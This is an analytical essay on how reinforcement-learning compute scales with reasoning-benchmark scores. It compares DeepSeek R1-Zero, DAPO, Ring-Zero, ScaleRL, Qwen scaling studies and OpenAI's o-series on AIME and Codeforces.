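Before DeepSeek disclosed the batch size, Epoch AI estimated the compute at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts per question, based on an earlier DeepSeek paper, and flagged this as its largest uncertainty. That was 128 times as many attempts per step as DeepSeek made. Epoch AI's cost estimate of about $1 million was only five times too high, because it also assumed that RL would use the processors about as efficiently as pretraining, which partly offset the first error. It considered a utilisation of 5% unrealistically low, but the disclosed figures suggest that actual utilisation was even lower.

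The gap between 10²² and 10²³ matters for any comparison with pretraining, though not for a width.

### Where to start counting

RL compute starts at zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so whoever makes the chart has to choose the first point. R1-Zero's run spans two orders of magnitude in steps if counted from step 100, three from step 10, and four from step 1. If the growth in answer length is included, the span in compute is about 3.0 orders of magnitude from step 100 and 4.1 from step 10. A statement that a model improved "over four orders of magnitude of RL" can therefore mean very little.

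Measuring between two scores avoids the problem only if the lower score is well above the base model's. R1-Zero began at 15.6%, so on a log axis its curve stays flat at that level until RL has had some effect. The published band's lower anchor of 20% is only 4 points higher, and the point where the run reaches it depends on what happened in the first few hundred steps. The human band's lower anchor of 33% is safer. A run from a base model that already scores 40% starts above both lower anchors, so it has no width on either band, however much RL follows.

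### The width for R1-Zero

In the first version of the curve that DeepSeek published, pass@1 is about 45% after 2,000 steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000. Each doubling of steps adds 10 to 12 points, a rate of about 37 points per tenfold increase.

Later steps use more compute because the answers are longer. If answer length follows the line above, the total number of tokens written up to step n is proportional to 500n + n²/2. Going from step 2,000 to step 8,000 then multiplies the steps by 4 but the compute by 12, and the slope falls to 20 points per tenfold increase in compute.

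| Band and method | Width in steps | Width in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Human band (33% to 87%), straight line | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Human band, log-odds | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Published band (20% to 80%), straight line | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Published band, log-odds | 1.8 | 3.3 |

A second estimate relies more on the ends of the curve than the fits do, which use only its middle. By interpolation, the run crossed 33% near step 1,000, and it ended at 77.9% on step 10,400. Between those points, it took ten times the steps and about 60 times the compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Gaining the remaining 9 points to the upper anchor would take another 0.4 orders of magnitude on the straight-line fit or 0.7 on the log-odds fit, for a total of 2.2 to 2.5.

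The second estimate is lower because the final score lies above the trend, which predicts 71% at step 10,400. DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, and both score and length jumped. The last 2,200 steps must therefore have used more compute than the simple line accounts for, so 2.2 is probably too low.

For R1-Zero, the human band is thus between 2.2 and 3.0 orders of magnitude wide, compared with 3.4 on the o3 launch chart. I would not read much into the difference, because the values are read off a chart, and an error of two points at each end of the fitted stretch would by itself move the estimate of 2.6 to anywhere between 2.2 and 3.2.

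If answers lengthened during OpenAI's runs as they did during R1-Zero's, the 3.4 orders of magnitude of compute on OpenAI's launch chart would correspond to about 1.9 orders of magnitude in training steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for R1-Zero.

### Three runs from one base model

No other open run allows such a full calculation, but three teams have trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, by RL alone. DeepSeek's run reached 47% on the 2024 AIME. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from near 0% to 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching 48.1% in a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's.

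Open-Reasoner-Zero's saving in steps is misleading because each step contains 128 questions with 64 attempts each, 16 times as many attempts as a DeepSeek-R1-Zero step. It also uses PPO, an older RL method that trains a second network of the same size to predict the reward, which roughly doubles the compute per token.

| Run on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | Updates | Attempts per update | Total attempts | Compute at equal answer length (DAPO = 1) |
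|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 47% | about 12,000 | 512 | 6.1 million | 2.5 |
| DAPO | 50% | about 6,000 | 512 | 3.1 million | 1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1% | 1,200 | 8,192 | 9.8 million | 6.4 |

The update counts for DeepSeek and DAPO are approximate because they are calculated from ratios the two teams reported. DAPO's total also leaves out attempts that the system generated and discarded. Even so, the run with the fewest steps probably used the most compute.

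All three runs ended at 7 or 7.5 problems out of 15. They crossed the lower anchor of the human band but remained far below the upper one, so estimating the band's width in compute from any of them requires a long extrapolation.

The open reports do show how much the training method matters. With the standard version of DeepSeek's method, Yu and colleagues got only 30%. They raised the score to 42% by changing how the reward treats overlong answers, the cap on updates and the weighting of tokens. Replacing questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail, because the model learns nothing from them, added another 8 points and brought the score to 50%. On R1-Zero's slope, the full 20-point gain would take about ten times as much compute.

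A more radical change of method may save more. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) sampled a few hundred solutions from a base model and found the tokens where it was most uncertain. They then trained the model only at those tokens, to prefer choices that had led to correct answers. Across three model families, this matched or beat RL-trained models at about a thousandth of the training cost. That thousandfold saving is as large as the increase in compute needed to cross the whole human band in R1-Zero's run. However, the baselines have at most 32 billion parameters and include Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.1%, so the result provides little evidence about progress from there to olympiad level.

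The base model matters at least as much. Hu and colleagues applied their recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.0% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| 7 billion | 17.9% | 15.6% | 81.4% |
| 32 billion | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% |

The 7-billion model never reached even the 20% anchor. The largest model matched the olympiad contestants' 90% on MATH but solved about half of one year's AIME problems and a third of the next year's. The width therefore depends on the exam as well as the model.

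### Ring-Zero, a run that reaches the upper anchor

The largest open run from a base model dates from July 2026. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two models from Ant Group's Ling-2.5 series without human-written solutions. The larger has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion per token, while the smaller has 104 billion and uses 7.4 billion. After the first stage of RL, the larger model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and the smaller scored 71.2%.

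So RL from a base model can score above 13 out of 15 in a single attempt. On the 2026 AIME, the large model scored 84.2% after the same stage, just short of the 13-problem anchor. It reached 92.5% after fine-tuning on its own shortened solutions and a second stage of RL.

The team used 320 H200 processors but does not report run time alongside its scores, so a width cannot be calculated. Training steps are a poor substitute for compute here, as with Microsoft AI's curve, because the limit on answer length doubled every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

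The large Ring model uses 8.5 times as much compute per token as the small one and scores 18 points higher. On R1-Zero's slope, 8.5 times as much RL compute would add about 19 points. If the two Ring runs used similar numbers of tokens, this rough comparison suggests that, in this range, extra RL compute raises scores about equally whether it goes to a larger model or a longer run. Tang and colleagues also write that the large model's advantage widens on harder tests, but their scores only partly support this. The gap is about 21 points on two sets from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament but 16 on the most recent set, where both models do worst.

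The same experiments show why published curves stop where they do. On the smaller model, a standard setup collapsed within about 800 steps, because small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the one that updates the model grew until learning failed. A remedy called IcePop delayed the collapse to about step 2,700. R1-Zero needed 8,000 steps to reach 67%, so a run that collapses this early might never show the upper part of its curve. Developers also leave failed and preliminary runs out of their reported compute. DeepSeek's 101,000 GPU-hours, for example, exclude its trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

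| Run | AIME 2024 | Disclosed RL compute | Width of the human band |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 15.6% to 77.9% | 101,000 H800-hours | 2.2 to 3.0, partly extrapolated |
| DAPO | near 0% to 50% | 3.1 million attempts | none, stops mid-band |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | up to 48.1% | 9.8 million attempts | none, stops mid-band |
| Ring-Zero, 104 billion, first stage | up to 71.2% | 320 H200s | none, stops below the upper anchor |
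| Ring-Zero, 1 trillion, first stage | up to 89.1% | 320 H200s | none, passes the upper anchor at unknown compute |

### Programming

Reports of open runs mostly give only final programming scores. R1-Zero finished with a Codeforces rating of 1,444, which DeepSeek places at the 80th percentile of competitors. The same run took the model close to olympiad qualification on AIME, so RL seems to have moved it less far through the human range in programming than in mathematics. Part of the difference may come from the training data, which had fewer programming questions than mathematical ones. The human range is also wider on Codeforces than on AIME.

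After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. The scores between stages are the closest thing in *DeepSeek-R1* to a curve of programming performance over training.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 1,444 |
| Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1,534 |
| After a first stage of RL | 74.0% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
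| Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 1,746 |
| After a second stage of RL (R1) | 79.8% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

In the last stage the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, which multiplies the model's odds of beating a given opponent by about five. The LiveCodeBench score rose by 1.3 points, and DeepSeek describes the gains in coding as marginal. The Codeforces ratings are based on ten contests, so some of the increase may be noise. The model's final rating of 2,029 is still below the top 1% of human competitors, which starts at about 2,150.

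A curve of training reward is a poor substitute for a curve of test scores. When DeepSeek used a learned model to reward helpful answers, the reward kept rising while performance fell in the one Codeforces curve it shows from during training. DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones, even when the reward came from a simple check of the answer.

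### Compute hidden in borrowed reasoning traces

R1's two stages of RL took 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. But R1 started RL at 59.0% on AIME, while R1-Zero started at 15.6%, because DeepSeek had first fine-tuned R1's base model on solutions derived from R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's GPU-hours are therefore part of the compute needed for R1, and DeepSeek includes them in its total of 147,000. When different companies train the two models, the compute reported for the second usually leaves out the compute used to train the first.

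Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used extremely little RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage consisted of 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, or about 46,000 attempts in all. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a few hundred times less than even the lower estimate for R1-Zero. Before RL, however, Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the figure excludes the RL compute OpenAI used to train o3-mini.

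The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, which is more than R1-Zero's but less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model, Llama 3.1 405B. This model too was first fine-tuned on another model's traces, those of R1. Adding all 147,000 of DeepSeek's GPU-hours would roughly double the total, but would overstate the model's share, since the same traces can train any number of models.

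Once a model has produced reasoning traces, training another model on them takes little compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's RL took. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on those 800,000 examples, without any RL, gave 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% from DeepSeek's RL on the same base model. Tang and colleagues reached 78.4%, also without RL, by fine-tuning on 100,000 traces from their own model. If scores rose with compute at the rate they did for R1-Zero, plain RL would need 1.3 and 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute to match these two results.

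Small models benefit in the same way. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers announced as surpassing OpenAI's o1-preview. Akgül and colleagues note that it started from a model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Open-Reasoner-Zero's model of the same size, trained by RL from an ordinary base model, scored 3.5% on AIME. DeepScaleR's RL curve shows only the improvement made after fine-tuning on the traces.

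R1-Zero may also have learned some of its reasoning from other models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher named Tunstall says that nobody can be completely sure R1 didn't learn from OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works without them. If such text helped, it raised R1-Zero's score before RL started, and some of the compute needed to reach the lower anchor was spent on OpenAI's models.

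## Controlled experiments on RL scaling

The runs in the open reports differ in base model, training problems, method and answer length, so comparing them can't show which of these differences makes one width larger than another. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed. They can also test a forecast by fitting a curve to the early part of a run, then continuing the run to see whether the results follow the curve.

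The largest set of such experiments, reported by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team tested design choices one at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and ran it on that model for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours for R1-Zero, but on slower chips and with a model that uses nearly five times as many parameters per token. Khatri and Madaan's team also ran ScaleRL for 50,000 GPU-hours on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 17 billion) for each token.

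Before RL, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on existing reasoning traces, so its RL curve, like R1's, leaves out part of its reasoning training. The team then ran RL on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for evaluation. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and its average pass rate is the score used in the fits.

### From an S-curve to a width

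Khatri and colleagues describe each run with a log-sigmoid law:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R0 is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling of the curve.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R0.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs on a logarithmic compute axis.

When R0 = 0 and A = 1, this is the S-curve from the log-odds calculations above, with k = 2.3 × B.

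To get a width from B, let g be the share of the total gain that the model has made so far, (R − R0) / (A − R0). Rearranging the law gives

g / (1 − g) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is 1/9 when the model has made 10% of its gain and 9 when it has made 90%. Between those points it grows by a factor of 81, so compute must grow by a factor of 81^(1/B), and

W = log10(81) / B = 2 × log10(9) / B ≈ 1.91 / B

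For the 100,000-hour run, B is 1.70 and A is 0.645. The width of the climb is therefore 1.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13, from about 3,000 to about 40,000 GPU-hours.

| Run | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | A | Width, 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, standard batch | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 1.0 |
| 8 billion, larger batch, 100,000 hours | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 1.2 |
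| 8 billion, trained on mathematics and code: mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 0.9 |
| Same run: code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 1.8 |

Small differences in the last column mean little. When the team varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size, the widths ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, and the team considers those curves essentially the same. The code score, however, took about twice as many orders of magnitude as the mathematics score from the same run to make the same share of its gain.

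C_mid doesn't appear in the formula for W. The larger batch roughly quadrupled C_mid, the compute the model needed to reach its halfway point, but the width hardly changed. These measurements support the argument Ord's critics made about constant handicaps.

### Ceilings

For anchors that are absolute scores, the same law gives

W = (1/B) × log10 [ (s_high − R0)(A − s_low) / ((A − s_high)(s_low − R0)) ]

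As the upper anchor s_high approaches the ceiling A, A − s_high shrinks to zero and W grows without limit. For an anchor above the ceiling, W is infinite. On the held-out problems, the 8-billion-parameter model cannot reach a 70% pass rate because its ceiling is 64.5%, while Scout, with a ceiling of 71%, just can. Getting close to a ceiling also takes a lot of compute. In the 100,000-hour run, going from 90% to 99% of the gain takes another 0.6 orders of magnitude, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes 0.6 more.

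The ceiling depends on both the training recipe and the base model. Training longer cannot make up for a recipe with a low ceiling, according to Khatri and colleagues' conference slides. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer had one of the largest effects, raising the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This change reduced the kind of software mismatch that made Ring-Zero's smaller model collapse. Replacing DAPO's update rule with CISPO also produced a large rise. DAPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger base model raised the ceiling too.

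Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the team averaged the learning signal over tokens, how it scaled the advantages and whether it penalised long answers. The most useful was to send each updated model to the processors generating answers immediately, even in the middle of an attempt, so that fewer processors stood idle.

This division is not clear-cut. The team later started from the complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, running each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants had nearly the same ceiling, within the error margin of 0.02. Going back to DAPO's rule lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which widens the climb by only 0.1 orders of magnitude of compute. Going back to lower precision made little difference on this model, so the nine-point gain from higher precision applied to a fragile recipe. Many low ceilings seem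 to come from instability. For example, the team's version of DeepSeek's recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts ran into the length limit.

A fitted ceiling also depends on the type of curve. Khatri and colleagues tried fitting a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the 100,000-GPU-hour run. It gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted from 5,000 hours onwards. The log-sigmoid law gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. This is good evidence that the run followed an S-curve, but such evidence requires a run long enough to flatten. Most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covered only the early part of the curve, and only the 20-million-parameter models had enough data to fit a full S-curve.

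Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of its RL compute, or 0.8 orders of magnitude less. The better base model moved the curve towards higher scores and lower compute but barely changed its width, the number of tenfold increases in compute from bottom to top, which was 1.2 for Scout and 1.1 for the 8-billion model. This comparison excludes any extra compute used to pretrain Scout.

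### One order of magnitude or nearly four?

On OpenAI's launch chart, going from 20% to 80% on AIME takes 3.7 to 3.9 orders of magnitude more compute. Under the log-sigmoid law, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, that slope corresponds to a B of 0.33. This is a fifth of the value for the long ScaleRL run, though the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The 1.1 orders of magnitude cover 80% of a run's total gain, whatever its size, while the published band covers a fixed gain of 60 points on an exam. If a run stops improving after 20 points, we can still measure the first width, but not the second, because the run never gains 60 points.

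ScaleRL also uses one fixed recipe on one fixed set of problems, which may not be true of OpenAI's runs. If a developer switches to a better recipe each time the old one levels off, the combined curve is a series of S-curves with rising ceilings, which can look like a straight line overall. Microsoft AI's curve, which includes restarts from better base models, may be such a series.

The test problems also differ. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, whereas an AIME paper runs from fairly easy to very hard questions. If a model learns the easy ones early and the hard ones much later, its average score climbs gradually even when it learns each problem quickly.

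The ScaleRL fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise fast and irregularly. That is 1.5% of the long run but a large part of a logarithmic axis. The run took 7,400 steps, averaging 13.5 GPU-hours each, so the omitted part is about 110 steps, and steps 1 to 110 span two orders of magnitude. The team reports that including this part barely matters, since B stays between 1.56 and 1.70 and the width between 1.1 and 1.2. But with one evaluation every 100 steps, it adds only about one data point, so it could hardly have changed the fit, however scores moved in that time.

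### The same comparison on AIME

The comparison would be fairer if both measures came from the same exam. Khatri and colleagues also plot AIME 2024 scores, which keep rising with compute, but their published constants are for the held-out problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) publish constants for AIME itself in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base with DeepSeek's method on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run they added 5,000 coding problems. Each run took 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 14.3%, the model trained only on mathematics scored 33.1%, and the model trained on both scored 46.2%.

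The team fitted both a log-linear and a log-sigmoid law against GPU-hours. The table shows the team's slopes in points per tenfold increase in compute, along with the widths calculated from them.

| Run and exam | Points per tenfold | Human band (33% to 87%), straight line | Fitted ceiling of the S-curve | Width, 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 36.1% | 1.6 |
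| Mathematics and code, AIME 2024 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 46.6% | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 26.2% | 1.1 |
| Mathematics and code, AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 35.8% | 2.0 |

On the 2024 exam, the two runs' slopes of 13 and 22 points lie on either side of OpenAI's 15.5 to 16.5, and R1-Zero's 20 is also between 13 and 22. The same two runs went from 10% to 90% of their own gain in 1.6 and 1.2 orders of magnitude, close to ScaleRL's 1.1. Most of the apparent conflict between ScaleRL and OpenAI therefore comes from the choice of measure. On absolute AIME scores, the controlled runs roughly agree with the developers' charts.

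The human-band widths in the table are extrapolated far beyond the training runs. On the 2024 exam, the mathematics run ended its 200 steps almost exactly at the lower anchor, and the mixed run got only a quarter of the way across the band. If the S-curves are right, neither run would ever reach the upper anchor, and on the 2025 exam the mathematics run wouldn't reach the lower one either.

The base model can score above those ceilings when trained without RL. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model, and it scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME.

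### Two laws that look alike until the run continues

The two laws fit the first 200 steps almost equally well, and on the 2024 AIME each explains at least 98% of the variation in scores. Cheng and colleagues then extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, and the laws' predictions diverged. The mathematics run generally stayed closer to the straight line, so its fitted ceiling of 36.1% on the 2024 AIME is probably too low. At 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, the score would pass that ceiling after about 1.7 times as much compute. The mixed run flattened on both mathematics tests, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better than the straight line, which overshot. There was only one run of each kind, so it isn't clear whether the coding problems caused the difference.

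Forecasts for programming were less stable. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted slopes are 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute for the mathematics run and 4.5 for the mixed run, and individual scores scatter more around the curve. For the mixed run, the same scores give a fitted ceiling of 48.5% if the team measures compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it counts training steps. Because the ceiling depends so heavily on the unit of compute, it isn't useful for predicting where a model will stop improving. The shallow slopes are consistent with ScaleRL, where code scores also rose over a wide range of compute, so both experiments suggest that programming takes more orders of magnitude than mathematics. Neither experiment has human scores on its coding problems, so neither can show how much compute it takes to go from student to olympiad level in programming.

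The fits against steps also help estimate how much of a width comes from answers getting longer. On both AIME exams, the slope per tenfold increase in steps is about 1.4 times the slope per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. In the formula W in compute = (k + 1) × W in steps, this makes k about 0.4. It was nearer 0.7 for R1-Zero, and the example for o1 assumed 1. If answers grew as slowly in OpenAI's runs as in these, the 3.4 orders of magnitude of compute that the human band covers in OpenAI's runs would correspond to 2.4 in steps.

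Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the two laws agree over a short stretch. They treat a language model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, with RL making valid strategies more likely. They prove that, under this model, both laws approximate the score with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's length, where length is the change in the probability of choosing a valid strategy. Almost any smooth curve would fit over a short stretch. Estimating the width of the human band requires a long stretch, where the proof gives much weaker guarantees.

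### How the slope depends on model size

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers the effect of model size in most detail. Its experiments apply the same RL procedure to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measure L, the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong. The fitted law is

log L = E − k × log C

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the errors by 10^(−k). The exponent k (a different constant from the ones above) grows with the number of parameters N and then saturates:

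k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0 / N)

For the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N0 is 13.1 billion parameters. The human band on AIME runs from 10 wrong answers out of 15 to 2. Under this law, that fivefold cut in errors takes 0.70 / k orders of magnitude.

| Parameters | k | Errors removed per tenfold increase in compute | Orders of magnitude for a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 15 |
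| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 7.3 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 6.1 |
| Limit for very large models | 0.135 | 27% | 5.2 |

The last column is much too pessimistic as a forecast for AIME. The experiments capped answers at 4,096 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's original limit, so the models could gain little from longer reasoning. The runs were also short, since one pass over the roughly 50,000 training problems takes about 100 steps. And the law is a power law that assumes a ceiling of 100%, an assumption that proved wrong for the long ScaleRL run.

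The comparison between model sizes is more useful than the absolute numbers. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters halves the width, and going on to 72 billion reduces it by only another sixth. A larger model isn't always better at equal compute. The 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one early on because each of its steps takes less compute, so it can take more of them.

The same law fits Meta's Llama 3 models, but with a different slope. Their K_max is 0.089, compared with 0.128 for Qwen models that were also instruction-tuned. For very large models, this implies a width 1.4 times as large for Llama as for Qwen.

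These experiments also address the objection that developers run out of good problems. With total training held fixed, reusing each problem up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance, while reusing each one 100 times led to overfitting. At least at this scale, a developer could therefore extend a run more than tenfold without finding new problems.

### How far the forecasts have been checked

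Every one of these laws matches the data it was fitted to, so the real test is what happens after the fitted stretch.

| Experiment | Fitted up to | Checked up to | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ScaleRL, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| ScaleRL, one choice undone at a time | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2.0 | 0.3 |
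| Qwen3-14B, both laws | 200 steps | 350 steps | nearly 2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, an alternative S-shaped law | first 30% of steps | all steps | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The longest check covers half an order of magnitude, while the human band on OpenAI's launch chart spans 3.4 orders of magnitude. ScaleRL's best-known forecast was also easy. On the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model reaches 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The total gain cannot exceed 64.5 points, so the forecast rise was at most 3 points, and the error margin on the ceiling alone is 2 points. The Scout forecast was somewhat harder, with a predicted rise of up to 6 points.

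Results outside language models give some reason for caution about longer forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in the survival game Craftax and fitted scaling laws that were accurate in that game. But the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training, and the study argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise uses the equations from ScaleRL and the Qwen2.5 experiments to interpret results, not as universal laws.

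Two runs with equal RL compute are also not necessarily equivalent, because they can divide it differently between writing attempts, updating the model and checking answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested different divisions of fixed compute budgets. When a simple rule checked the answers, the training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a second language model graded the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, because the grading used up compute. On 500 test problems, final accuracy differed by less than two points between the kinds of reward, which is within the noise. Nobody has yet shown that the division changes a width.

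The ScaleRL fits also come from a single set of mathematics problems and two base models. According to Interconnects, this is an important limitation because harder problems or a stronger base model could change the curve. In its view, such fits are mainly useful for deciding which recipe deserves a long run. Khatri and colleagues had the same aim, for which a forecast over a factor of two in compute is often enough.

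## Olympiad problems and programming contests

AIME has only 15 problems, so it can barely measure progress once a model solves 14 of them. Evidence about higher levels has to come from Codeforces and the olympiads, but developers have published many final scores and very few training curves for these contests.

### OpenAI's models on Codeforces

OpenAI rated its models by simulating twelve Codeforces contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a model could submit ten programs per problem and got credit if any passed every test. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, which favors a model because it can work on all the problems at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed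 submissions. It then calculated the rating that best fitted the model's places in the twelve contests.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with further RL on programming) | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2,214 | 98 |
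| o3, early checkpoint | 2,724 | 99.8 |

A rating of 2,724 falls in the site's International Grandmaster tier, which runs from 2,600 to 2,999 according to *FAIR* (2025), a study of language models in programming contests. OpenAI calculated that this rating would place o3 among the 200 best active competitors.

Only one step in the table has a known ratio of RL compute. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the 865 points between it and o1 cannot be divided by a number of tenfold increases. OpenAI has not said how much more RL o1 had than o1-preview, or how much it added to make o1-ioi. But o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, which gives

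2,724 − 1,673 = 1,051 rating points per tenfold increase

*CodeElo* puts the threshold for the top 1% of Codeforces users 1,084 rating points above the median. Dividing that gap by the points gained per order of magnitude of compute shows that going from the median to the top 1% takes 1.0 order of magnitude. Among recently active competitors, the median is 1,143 and the top 1% starts at about 2,400, a gap of about 1,260 points, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. On OpenAI's launch chart, crossing the human range on AIME took 3.4 orders of magnitude.

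A width this small is hard to believe. In the controlled experiments, code scores rose over more orders of magnitude of compute than mathematics scores. The jump of 1,051 rating points is also suspiciously large. It multiplies the odds of solving a given Codeforces problem by more than 400, while ten times as much RL compute roughly doubles the odds of solving an AIME problem on the launch chart. An AIME average understates the change in the odds on any one problem, but probably not by a factor of 200. The slope also comes from only two points, both well above the median competitor. Applying it to the lower half of the human range assumes that o1's early training was equally productive.

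### What else separated o3 from o1

The most measurable difference is in how o3 chose its submissions. For each problem, OpenAI had o3 write 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function picked the ten to submit. For example, on one problem rated 2,300, the scoring function ranked a correct program first, even though only 6 of the 1,162 were correct. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time.

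OpenAI lists the number of correct programs for each of the 102 problems in the twelve contests, so the effect can be estimated for the whole set. The last column below gives the rating at which a human competitor would be expected to solve as many problems as the model, calculated by applying the Codeforces formula to the problems' ratings.

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems o3 solves, out of 102 | Equivalent human rating |
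|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 46 | about 2,100 |
| Ten, chosen at random | 62 | about 2,500 |
| The ten best-ranked of 1,162 | 73 | about 2,800 |

The last figure is slightly above OpenAI's 2,724, which is based on contest placings instead of the number of problems solved. By this estimate, ranking adds about 300 rating points. If OpenAI tested o1 without ranking, the step from o1 to o3 shrinks to about 750 points when both models use the same selection, and the width grows to between 1.4 and 1.7 orders of magnitude. Selection mattered even more for o1-ioi. Additional RL on programming raised its rating by 134 points, and selecting among its programs added another 407 without further training.

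The factor of ten is also uncertain for this comparison. It describes the o3 that OpenAI launched in April 2025, but the Codeforces rating belongs to an earlier checkpoint, which may have had less RL. The factor also covers RL on all subjects, and OpenAI has not published programming's share of the training for either model. If that share had risen fivefold between the two models, RL compute on programming would have grown by a factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, and all of these widths would be 1.7 times as large.

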